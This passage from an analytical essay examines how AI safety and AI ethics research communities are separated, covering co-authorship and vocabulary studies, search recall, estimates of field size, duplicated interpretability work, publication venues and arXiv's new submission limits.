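The overlap extends beyond the few papers that discuss both fields. Disengaged safety papers drew 28% of their categories from the ethics lists, and disengaged ethics papers drew 17% of theirs from the safety lists. Many researchers therefore work on the other field's subjects without discussing its arguments, which is where duplicated work is most likely. The two collections have also become more alike over time, mainly because the safety papers' language has moved towards that of the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all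 scientific prose more similar.

Research on testing provides a good example of parallel work. In the ethics collection, Eriksson and colleagues complain that many benchmark makers never clearly define what their scores are meant to capture. In the safety collection, Levinstein and Herrmann examine probes, tools meant to detect whether a language model represents a sentence as true. They warn that a probe might be picking up something else, such as whether the sentence contains the word "not". Both groups are asking whether a test measures what its users think it does, so an answer from either could be useful to the other.

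When researchers discuss the other field, they often write about human values. "Alignment" is the most ambiguous word the fields share, and it is also the subject they are most likely to argue about. About a quarter of the bridging papers and three-eighths of the confrontational ones dealt with reward modelling and learning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. In some bridging papers, researchers use a safety technique to ask whose values a system should follow. In the confrontational papers, they often question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into one target.

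### How the safety community formed

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues, is the best-known attempt to explain why researchers work apart, which counting papers can't do. Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the far future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

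They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the consequences of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums, and chooses a career reducing risks from AI. She then builds language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. She can do all of this without meeting anyone from AI ethics.

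In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that many members of the AI safety community had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, and some philosophy, and had read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. They also had their own funders, think tanks and polling organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly reports that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside universities, which avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

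*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, summarises Ahmed and her colleagues' ethnography as finding that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but also created a risk that everyone would think alike. If so, the jargon is partly a sign of membership. Someone who learns to say "mesa-optimisation" (roughly, a trained system developing a goal of its own) has usually also learned which forum to read and whose opinions the community respects.

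Ahmed is a critic of this community. In the interview she called ChatGPT's public release "a marketing stunt" and said that institutions had fallen for hype. Her account of where members came from and how they published doesn't depend on those opinions, but a sympathetic researcher might have described the same urgency and informality as strengths. The fieldwork began in 2022, and the community has changed a great deal since.

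Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded AI ethics from their study, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that an equivalent study of AI ethics is largely lacking. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) fills part of this gap with interviews of 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists. It argues that ethics work based on automation and numbers gained some legitimacy, while work based on people's lived experience did not. An engineer who uses a fairness metric and an activist who was wrongly arrested because of face recognition may therefore have unequal standing within AI ethics.

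AI safety has internal boundaries too. In their map of 200 papers, the PhD students found that the leading AI companies produce a lot of research but collaborate surprisingly little with outsiders. A small group of people with several affiliations connects the network, which *What holds AI safety together* describes as closer to a "trading zone" between institutions than to a unified field. The students chose the papers by hand and asked readers to correct the selection, so the finding is provisional. But it suggests that a safety researcher at a university may be nearly as separate from one at OpenAI as from a colleague in AI ethics.

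### Combining the evidence

All three kinds of evidence support the claim that ethics and safety researchers form different social groups. Each group writes mostly with its own colleagues and rarely discusses the other's arguments, and the fieldwork suggests that at least one group has its own route from first book to first job. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) similarly traces the groups to different disciplines and cultures and says that in many cases they "have not substantively interacted", which makes it easier for them to talk past each other. The size of the separation is much less certain, because neither the 83.1% nor the 95.4% figure comes with a comparison to another pair of fields.

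The studies also differ in what they count as "AI safety". Roytburg and Miller define it by a set of keywords. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it mostly by the laboratories that do the work, and their collection ranges from deceptive models to robots with noisy data. Ahmed's group studied a community concerned with human extinction. A researcher who writes a conference paper on robustness may never have visited a forum about the far future, so the group's fieldwork can't explain why that researcher doesn't write with ethicists.

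This evidence also doesn't show that different names keep the groups apart. The separation could just as easily have produced the names, since people who train, publish and look for jobs in different places will develop different words. A better test would be to take pairs of papers on the same problem, one from each field, and check whether the later one cites the earlier. If the later papers cited earlier work from their own field much more often than equally relevant work from the other, that would be direct evidence of fragmentation. Researchers could then check whether the gap was smaller for problems that have the same name in both fields.

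Both large studies also measured only how separate ethics researchers are from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller counted "machine ethics" as an ethics keyword and "formal verification" as a safety keyword, so their results can't show whether machine ethicists are separate from fairness researchers, or whether people who work on verification are separate from those who work on alignment. Safety engineers such as Ladkin and Dobbe complain that AI safety researchers ignore their discipline, but neither study measured how separate those two groups are.

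## Does mixed vocabulary hide earlier work?

Mixed vocabulary hides some earlier work. A search that uses only one field's words misses nearly half of the papers on AI safety and AI ethics, although most of the missed papers would be of little use to the person searching. In the best-documented case of repeated research, the later researchers mostly hadn't read outside their own group, and this mattered more than differences in vocabulary.

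### Why searches fail

Computer users in the 1980s often had to type exactly the right word to get what they wanted. For *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues collected the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas. The chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20% in every area. The blogger Patrick Durusau quotes a similar figure of 10 to 20% from the group's 1983 report.

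If shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on of people choose each possible word, two people choose the same word with probability p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …. Five equally popular words would give 5 × 0.2², or 20%. If the sum is below 0.20, the square of the most popular word's share must be too, so that share is below 45%. A search system that recognises only the most popular word will therefore fail more than half of its users. Furnas and his colleagues proposed storing many alternative names for each object. In a passage that Durusau also quotes, they report that this made people's attempts three to five times as successful.

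An engineer who searches for "reward hacking" faces the same problem when the paper she needs uses "specification gaming" or "proxy label", but her chance of finding it is probably better than 20%. The people in the study hadn't learned their words from one another, whereas researchers pick up terms from the papers they read. An abstract also contains a hundred words or more, which gives a search several chances to match. The study is a better guide to cases where researchers in two fields name the same thing independently.

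A good search also doesn't help people who have no reason to make it. In the mid-1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical articles. One set of 25 supported the claim that fish oil in the diet causes certain changes in the blood. The other set of 34 dealt with how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold. Together the articles suggested that fish oil might help these patients, which nobody had proposed in print. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two such literatures "complementary". They were particularly interested in pairs where neither literature cites the other and no third article cites both. Swanson later reported that a small trial with 32 patients had supported his idea, though the researchers who ran it concluded only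 that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure" and delay the spasms that cut off circulation.

The connection went unnoticed mainly because fish oil researchers had no reason to read about Raynaud's disease, not because of vocabulary. Both sets of articles described the blood changes in terms that Swanson could match. Different names for those changes would have made the connection even harder to find.

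### What a search in one vocabulary misses

Neither of those examples is about AI. For AI papers, the collection that Roytburg and Miller assembled for their study of co-authorship allows a direct estimate. Of its 6,442 papers, 2,874 match only safety keywords, 2,959 match only ethics keywords, and 609 match both. Recall, the share of all relevant papers that a search finds, is then:

- Safety keywords alone: (2,874 + 609) / 6,442 = 3,483 / 6,442 = 54%
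- Ethics keywords alone: (2,959 + 609) / 6,442 = 3,568 / 6,442 = 55%

True recall is probably lower, because the collection leaves out relevant papers that match no keyword. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on papers they already knew to be relevant, and the lists matched 68 of 75 safety papers and 60 of 75 ethics papers. If the lists miss other papers at the same rate, the total is about 7,480 papers and recall falls to 47% for safety words and 48% for ethics words. Even these figures overstate recall, because the test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. They also apply only to a searcher who tries more than a hundred terms.

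Adding keywords to a search finds more of the relevant papers but also brings in irrelevant ones. Roytburg and Miller's language model discarded 46% of the papers their keywords matched. Their safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", which researchers use in every branch of computer science. The model discarded 65% of the matches at the language-processing conferences, compared with 2% at ICLR, one of the large machine-learning conferences.

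Whether a recall of 54% matters depends on the question. A civil servant who wants to know what researchers have learned about harm from AI needs both halves of the collection. An engineer who studies hidden backdoors in models loses very little by missing papers on copyright or predictive policing, which are both ethics keywords. The loss is most serious for someone whose problem appears in both fields. For example, a designer of hospital software who searched for "reward hacking" and "objective misspecification" could easily miss the study by Obermeyer and his colleagues, which has "racial bias" in its title. The designer would learn from that study not to use cost as a stand-in for illness.

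The overlap in what the fields study gives a rough estimate of how many useful papers a search misses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that even in ethics papers that barely discuss safety research, 17% of the subject categories came from the safety lists. Suppose that 17% of the 2,959 ethics-only papers, about 500, would be useful to safety researchers. A search with safety words would then find 3,483 of about 3,990 useful papers, or 87%. The corresponding share for safety papers was 28%, so a search with ethics words would find 82% of the papers useful to ethics researchers. These are loose estimates, because the percentages come from a different collection and count categories instead of papers, but they suggest that a search misses far fewer than half of the useful papers. The missing papers may be more useful than average, though, since researchers are likely to know their own field's work.

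### How the size of the field depends on its definition

Estimates of the field's size vary widely depending on which words or papers are counted. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote a separate database query for each subfield and adjusted it until about 90% of the results were relevant. They counted "friendly AI", "machine ethics" and existential risk from AI as parts of AI ethics, which they treated as a branch of AI safety. Their query for value alignment required the word "ethics", so it would have missed technical papers that didn't use it. They left out verification because they couldn't write a query that gave clean results.

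Citations offer a way round some of these problems. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups papers by their citation links, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for groups in which at least 5% of the papers used a safety keyword, then read samples to decide which groups to keep. This let them include many related papers that used other words. They kept eight groups containing 15,197 papers, of which they estimated about 12,500 were relevant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper with the cleaning robot, was in a ninth group with Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near*. They left that group out of the total because it wasn't mainly technical.

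The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, has the broadest definition, which counts research that helps AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". This covers robustness, explanation, alignment and bias. It usually excludes arguments about what fairness means, most work on privacy, and research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not count here either. CSET's staff labelled a sample of articles, and ETO trained a classifier to imitate their judgments. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles by authors at American organisations from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 overall.

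Even ETO's own figures are hard to compare between releases. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, of which about 13,500 (30%) had at least one author at an American organisation. The newer figures replace 2018 with 2024, a much busier year for AI research, yet include fewer American articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which may explain much of the drop.

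Two other recent counts cover only conferences. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", another name for much of the same work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three conferences. It put fairness, truthfulness, and general work on reliability and explanation in separate categories.

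| Source | What it counts | Method | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy | A database query for each subfield | 1985–2019 | No overall total |
| Toner and Acharya | Robustness, interpretability and learning goals from people | Citation groups, checked by hand | Up to 2021 | 15,197 |
| ETO | Work on making AI function as intended with few side effects | Trained classifier, all English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (implied by the American share) |
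| Roytburg and Miller | AI safety and AI ethics | Keywords, then a language model, at twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 6,442 |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI, including privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | Keywords at six conferences | 2025 | 1,521, of which 641 on security and safety |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Safety of advanced AI, including interpretability and misalignment | Language model at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328, of which 744 in 2025 |

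Some of the variation is because ETO includes journals and Stanford doesn't. But the definitions matter even when the sources overlap. For 2025, Stanford found 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences, while the LessWrong analysis found 744 safety papers at just three of the six. Interpretability is the largest category in the LessWrong count, and Stanford probably files much of it under "transparency and explainability". A language model can also identify a relevant paper that contains none of Stanford's keywords.

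The two sources also give opposite impressions of growth. Responsible AI has stayed at roughly 8% of papers at the large general conferences since 2019 in Stanford's count, while safety rose from 0.3% of papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 at three of those conferences in the LessWrong count. Someone could cite Stanford to show that the field's share has stagnated or LessWrong to show a boom, and either claim would be accurate for the papers counted.

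### Cases of repeated work

Complaints about repeated work are common, but detailed cases are rare, and the best ones concern interpretability. If the later researchers in a case would have found the earlier work by searching for their own terms, vocabulary probably wasn't to blame.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two groups that study the inner workings of language models. The older group grew out of natural-language processing. It was publishing on the subject by 2016 and held its own workshop in 2018. The newer group, which has close ties to AI safety, calls its work "mechanistic interpretability". Chris Olah introduced that name in 2020 to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. He was studying image models at the time, and in 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models.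 According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer group moved into the subject without engaging the people already working on it.

They write that researchers are now often "reinventing their methods and rediscovering their findings", and give many parallels. By 2019 the older group had linked individual neurons in language models to sentiment, grammar and bias. The newer group also tries to trace behaviour to particular neurons and small sub-networks. The older group had also argued about probes, which are tools for detecting what a model represents. In 2018 and 2019 critics showed that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, so a successful probe could be poor evidence of what the model had learned. The newer group also uses probes, along with a related tool, the sparse autoencoder, which is meant to split a model's activity into simpler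 features. Both tools face similar objections, and recent proposals for testing them resemble the older ones.

The newer group has also made original discoveries. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit it with explaining how pairs of components in a model work together to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after ABABA. Earlier researchers had mostly described such components one at a time.

Differences in vocabulary explain little of this repetition. Both groups used "interpretability", "neurons", "attention" and "language models", so an ordinary search would have turned up the older papers. A likelier cause is what newcomers read. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that in popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability, the reading on language models often starts with papers from 2021 or 2022. Someone who learns the subject from these tutorials may never hear of the first five years of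 that work.

The name may have made matters worse. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- research that identifies the causes of a model's behaviour inside the model
- any research on a model's internals
- any research by the newer group
- all research on interpreting AI models

Under the third meaning, two papers with the same method can have different labels because different people wrote them. A student who thinks the label refers to a method could then skip the older papers, believing they use a different one. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older group, so they have an interest in seeing it credited, but their examples are specific enough for others to check.

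In a 2023 forum comment posted as scasper, Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, similarly accused AI safety's interpretability researchers of "redundant work in isolation". One of his examples was their work on polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more features than it has neurons. Other machine-learning researchers had already studied how to make a model represent each feature separately, which they called "disentanglement". Toner and Acharya's map contained a group of 339 papers mainly on disentanglement, but they left the group out of their safety count because few of its papers seemed relevant.

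Vocabulary is a more plausible cause here, because a search for "superposition" or "polysemantic" would miss most papers on disentanglement. But disentanglement researchers mostly try to train models whose features are separate from the start, while superposition researchers usually want to take apart an existing model, so only some of the earlier results would help with superposition.

Casper's other example has less to do with names. To explain a neural network as a readable program, somebody has to write that program. Computer scientists have long studied how to generate programs automatically, which they call program synthesis. Casper thought that safety researchers had wasted effort on toy problems because they failed to see the connection. A list of synonyms would not have helped them, since "program synthesis" isn't another name for interpretability. As with fish oil and Raynaud's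 disease, somebody had to notice that one literature was relevant to the other. Casper accepted that describing an old idea in new terms can be productive, but he didn't think these cases were good examples of that. His comment is an expert's opinion and doesn't measure how much work was wasted.

Some safety research never appears in journals, so a philosopher searching a journal database would miss it even with the right terms. Juric and colleagues observed that a considerable amount of interesting safety work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which they thought made reinvention more likely. They also noted that some organisations, including MIRI, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of their work.

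Researchers sometimes build on earlier work that had different aims instead of repeating it. Three of Toner and Acharya's eight groups consist largely of research on robots that learn from people, and many of the researchers wanted more responsive robots, not safer AI. One of the most-cited papers in these groups is Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's from 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Russell later became a leading figure in AI safety and brought the method and its name with him.

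### How much better search tools help

Software can now match papers by meaning. In semantic search, a language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then returns the papers whose lists are closest to the query's, even if they share none of its words. A search for a hospital model that "predicted the wrong thing" could bring up papers on both label-choice bias and misspecified objectives. A chatbot can also suggest other fields' terms before a search, a quick way to produce the lists of alternative names that Furnas and his colleagues recommended.

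Researchers were trying to automate discoveries like Swanson's well before chatbots. In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) used software that represented the medical literature as a network of simple claims. With some human help, it recovered the links between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. This was easier than making a new discovery, because they already knew which connection to look for.

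There is good evidence that language models can sort AI papers by subject. Roytburg and Miller checked their model's filtering on a sample of 120 papers. Its agreement with two human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91 and 0.94, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other (0.93). But deciding whether a paper is about AI safety or ethics is easier than deciding whether it solves a particular problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's model agreed with them much less often when judging how far each paper engaged with the other field.

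Reading every paper has also become practical. The LessWrong team covered more than seven years of three major conferences with support from a rapid grant. A research group could do the same for its own question by describing a fault in plain language and asking a model which papers deal with it. This would remove most of the need to choose keywords, although it would miss unpublished work.

None of these results measures how much repetition the tools prevent. A direct test would give researchers from each field a problem that the other field had already studied, and compare how often they found the earlier work with keywords and with a language model. It should also include some researchers who were not told to search. Better tools would hardly have helped the newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, who could have found the older papers with an ordinary search.

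## Does it make the work harder to publish?

There is little direct evidence that mixed names make this research harder to publish. The large machine-learning conferences accept hundreds of safety papers a year, and AI ethics has had its own conferences since 2018. Complaints about difficulty publishing are most convincing for theory and philosophy, which have had few obvious places to publish. But many safety researchers never send their work to a journal or conference, often for reasons unrelated to its name.

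### Where each field publishes

AI ethics researchers can publish at the FAccT and AIES conferences, which take papers from law, philosophy and social science as well as computer science. They also publish in philosophy and technology journals. When Juric and colleagues counted articles up to 2019, *AI and Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology* had published the most on AI ethics, with 32 each. Researchers who study attacks on models and defences against them have had a conference, SaTML (Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning), since 2023.

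AI safety researchers publish most of their peer-reviewed papers at the large conferences. The rest of their work appears at workshops, on preprint servers and company websites, and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. When ETO set out to count safety papers, it found no authoritative journal of AI safety and no single category for the subject in the leading research repositories. On arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, authors choose among categories such as artificial intelligence, machine learning, cryptography and security, and computers and society.

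Some conferences have begun to include alignment and safety in their tracks and subject areas. AAAI ran a special track on AI alignment at its 2025 and 2026 meetings. ICLR's subject areas for 2025 submissions included "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations", which put much of AI safety and AI ethics under one heading.

Yampolskiy had called for peer-reviewed AI safety journals in 2013. The most ambitious attempt so far, the Alignment Journal, opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced. It wants papers whose main claim would still matter if a reader deleted any particular model, dataset or benchmark from them. A theorem would qualify, as would a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors of the Alignment Journal also welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in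 the most advanced models, and work that connects alignment with fields such as decision theory, learning theory, social choice and moral philosophy. They reject some common kinds of paper without review:

- benchmarks and datasets
- tests of what a model can or tends to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- interpretability results without a formal claim about what such findings can establish

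The journal will therefore serve only a small part of AI safety. Most of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted were on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, and much of that work concerns particular models. Conferences already publish papers of this kind.

Most of AI ethics also falls outside the journal's scope. The editors are currently unlikely to review papers on "societal impacts, ethics, and governance of AI", though they may do so later. They might therefore review a paper on whose values an AI should follow if it were presented as moral philosophy about alignment, but reject it if it were presented as AI ethics. This is plausible, though nobody has reported such a case.

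The journal's name has caused some confusion. *An alignment journal coming soon*, by the managing editors MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), described plans for the journal, and a commenter asked why they had chosen "alignment" for what sounded like theoretical AI safety. The commenter was studying which kinds of AI would be safe even if their values didn't match ours, and doubted that "alignment" covered that work.

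### How a missing category could hurt a paper

Suppose a researcher proves that an AI trained to share human values only approximately will cause a disaster once it becomes powerful enough. If she sends the paper to a large conference, software will probably help choose the reviewers by comparing her text with their earlier papers. Unusual terms could make it suggest the wrong people, although newer software compares meaning as well as words. A reviewer who mostly reads experimental papers might ask for benchmark results, which her proof doesn't need. If she takes the paper to a workshop instead, she will get comments and an audience, but perhaps no formal publication to show a hiring committee.

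The founders of the Alignment Journal make similar complaints about every place where alignment researchers now publish.

| Where the work appears | Advantages, in the founders' view | Their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional journals | Thorough review and academic standing | Slow, expensive and conservative; often unfamiliar with alignment |
| Machine-learning conferences | Prestige; faster than journals | Rushed, poorly motivated reviewers; too much emphasis on short-term performance |
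| Workshops | Some good alignment research | Weak quality control; costly to attend; no formal publication |
| Preprints, reports and forums | Very fast; a few papers get close scrutiny | Little expert review for most work, and little academic credit for reviewers |

The founders know the field well, but they were arguing for a new journal and gave no figures for rejected papers. Several of their objections, such as slow journals and rushed reviewers, apply to most of machine learning and have nothing to do with names. The complaint about performance is also more about reviewers' habits than official policy. ICLR, for example, tells its reviewers that a paper can be worth accepting without record-breaking results.

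MacKinlay and Riedel make a narrower, more plausible claim. They say that some kinds of alignment research lack suitable reviewers, and that careful foundational work often has the wrong "shape" for a machine-learning conference. Soon after it opened, the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three. This fits the first claim, but it is weak evidence because a new journal would struggle to find reviewers in any field. It does show that creating a category doesn't by itself supply people who can judge the papers. The founders planned to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 a paper.

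The LessWrong analysis is the best evidence against a general barrier to publication. It found that safety's share of papers at three large conferences had grown rapidly since 2019, while researchers still disagreed about what "AI safety" meant. But a count of accepted papers doesn't measure how many good papers the conferences rejected, and some topics, such as control and scheming, remain rare there.

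ICLR makes rejected papers and their reviews public, so researchers could check whether safety and ethics papers are accepted less often than other papers with similar scores. Better still, they could send reviewers the same paper with different labels in the title and abstract. A difference in scores between the "machine ethics" and "alignment" versions would be direct evidence that names affect publication.

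### Jargon and citations

The best-known evidence about vocabulary comes from cave research, which *Jargon in Science* describes as unusually heavy in jargon because anthropologists, geologists, zoologists and ecologists all bring their own terms to it. In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) analysed 21,486 articles from the field. They compiled a list of jargon from the glossaries of cave-science encyclopedias, then compared each paper's share of jargon with its citations, adjusting for the paper's age.

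Papers with more jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. Science's *Want other scientists to cite you?* (2021) reports a steep drop once jargon reached 1% of the abstract, or two words in 200. The pattern held in both cave-science and multidisciplinary journals.

The study doesn't prove that jargon drove readers away, because papers on narrow subjects probably use more specialised words and interest fewer people. In *Jargon for Trouble*, Noichl found a similar pattern in 64,813 philosophy papers and couldn't tell which explanation was right. He had no list of philosophical jargon, so he measured how rare each word was in ordinary English. Ten years after publication, papers with simpler titles had about 0.92 more citations than those with more complicated ones, compared with an average of 6.45 citations. Articles in 20 highly regarded journals had slightly rarer words in their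 titles than articles elsewhere, so jargon wasn't simply a sign of weaker journals.

The results of larger comparisons are less clear. *Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) measured two kinds of jargon in 12 million abstracts: words that appear mostly in a single discipline, and common words with a special meaning, such as "kernel", which means one thing in computing and another in farming. It then examined how each kind related to the number of citations that papers from 2000 to 2014 received within five years.

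In computer science, ten more distinctive words per hundred were associated with about 8% fewer expected citations (coefficient −0.87, e^(−0.87 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92), and ten more special meanings per hundred with about 7% more (coefficient +0.71, e^(0.71 × 0.1) ≈ 1.07). In psychology, both were associated with more citations.

"Alignment" and "safety" are common words with special meanings, so the computer science result gives no reason to think they reduce papers' citations overall, but they may limit who cites those papers. Lucy and colleagues also measured how many subfields cited each paper, how evenly the citations were spread and how unlike one another the subfields were. In computer science, papers that used more distinctive words, or more common words with special meanings, tended to be cited by a narrower range of subfields. For distinctive words, this was true in all 19 fields they studied.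 If the same holds for AI safety, its vocabulary would do more to keep work from reaching ethicists and safety engineers than to reduce its total citations. These findings are also correlations, and Lucy and colleagues don't claim that jargon caused the difference.

The evidence for writing plainly is also mixed. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a 2024 guide for authors, recommends common terms because they make papers easier to find and tend to be associated with more citations. But *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, a 2015 study of abstracts in several disciplines, found that half of the usual writing recommendations, including to be brief and clear, were associated with fewer citations when followed.

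These studies offer only indirect evidence about whether AI safety papers get published. They covered only published papers, so they cannot show whether jargon leads reviewers to reject work. They also did not compare rival names for the same subject. Jargon and naming are separate problems, because abstracts in a field with one agreed name can still be full of jargon, and a conference reviewer may find a paper on "friendly AI" easy to read but still think it sounds like science fiction.

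### Why researchers leave work unreviewed

Speed is an obvious reason to post on a forum rather than submit to a journal. A researcher who tests a new model may find that a better one has replaced it before a journal replies. On a forum, she can post her results and read comments the same day. The founders of the Alignment Forum gave this reason in 2018, in a passage that Pablo (2022) quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum. They said that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

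They thus distrusted how peer review was usually run more than the idea of it. Eight years later, the Alignment Journal's founders, who come partly from the same community, judged that forums had only partly succeeded. In their experience, a few popular posts got deep scrutiny while most research got little expert attention.

Some work also goes unpublished because of secrecy, which a better category wouldn't change. MIRI would still have withheld some of its work for security reasons, and a company would still keep secret a method that its products depend on.

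Many safety researchers don't need journal papers. A university department may count publications when hiring or promoting, but an AI company can judge its researchers by whether their methods work on its models. A report on the company's website may also reach more of the people these researchers want to influence than a journal article would. An academic philosopher who moves into AI safety has more to lose by posting work on a forum instead of publishing it in a journal, because a later hiring committee may not count the posts.

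Someone could separate these explanations by asking researchers with unreviewed papers whether they had submitted them and, if so, whether conferences had rejected the papers as off-topic. Researchers who never submitted would also need to be asked why, because some may have expected no suitable reviewers.

### arXiv's new limits

So much safety work appears as preprints that arXiv's rules matter more to the field than most journals' rules. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in all subjects. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. The server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, along with almost 9,000 support requests. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in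 two years, much faster than in the rest, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology publication QbitAI.

The limit of two submissions a month will probably have little effect on research teams. It applies to the person who submits a paper, and telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. Independent researchers who work alone can't do this, and 闻乐 notes that a rejected paper still counts towards the limit. Few people write more than two careful papers a month, though, so the usual effect would be a wait of a few weeks. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the limit's first month.

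An earlier change may matter more. In late 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring peer review before posting survey articles and position papers, because AI had made them easy to produce in bulk. The Decoder reports that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but moderators used to let some through. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, can still be posted without peer review.

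Young fields depend heavily on papers that set out what to study. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did this for much of AI safety, appeared as an arXiv preprint in 2016 and has no conference or journal version. Today arXiv's moderators might ask for it to be reviewed first. There are more places to submit it than in 2016, because ICML and NeurIPS now have position paper tracks. The Alignment Journal might not help, because it rejects agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution and requires a preprint on arXiv or a similar server. The paper could still go on a forum, but people who search academic databases would be less likely to find it there.

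The increase in papers may hurt the field more than the limits do. When the AI category was small, an expert could look through the new preprints and notice good work by an unknown author. Now that there are six times as many, experts are more likely to rely on peer review or a familiar name, which puts researchers without a suitable journal or conference at a greater disadvantage.

### Does "alignment" favour the easier half of the problem?

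The forum contributor Roko proposed the terms "aimability" (getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal) and "goalcraft" (choosing the goal). In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, Roko argues that almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. Roko thinks that because "alignment" covers both and goalcraft has no common name of its own, researchers drift towards aimability, where they can quickly "show a concrete improvement on a metric and publish a paper".

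Aimability is plausibly easier to publish. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more often can report the improvement as a percentage, but a philosopher who argues that the model should refuse some instructions has nothing similar to measure. When a commenter asked MacKinlay and Riedel about speculative philosophy, one of the journal's organisers answered that even "a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new technical journal. The organiser added that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor for it. The senior editors now include the philosopher Seth Lazar, and the journal welcomes moral philosophy.

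The way people count papers can make the imbalance look larger. Under ETO's definition, an article about how to make AI systems follow utilitarian values would probably count as safety research, but one arguing that developers should choose utilitarian values over another moral theory probably wouldn't. Someone who relied on ETO's figures could conclude that hardly anyone works on goals, when many of the people who do aren't counted.

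Roko's explanation for the imbalance is weaker. Researchers would prefer problems with a clear metric even if the two halves had separate names, and companies pay for models that follow instructions. Roko also says the imbalance arose because Yudkowsky discouraged discussion of what the world should be like after superhuman AI, expecting people to waste time arguing about politics. In informal Twitter polls, Roko asked what the word meant, not how people had chosen their research topics.

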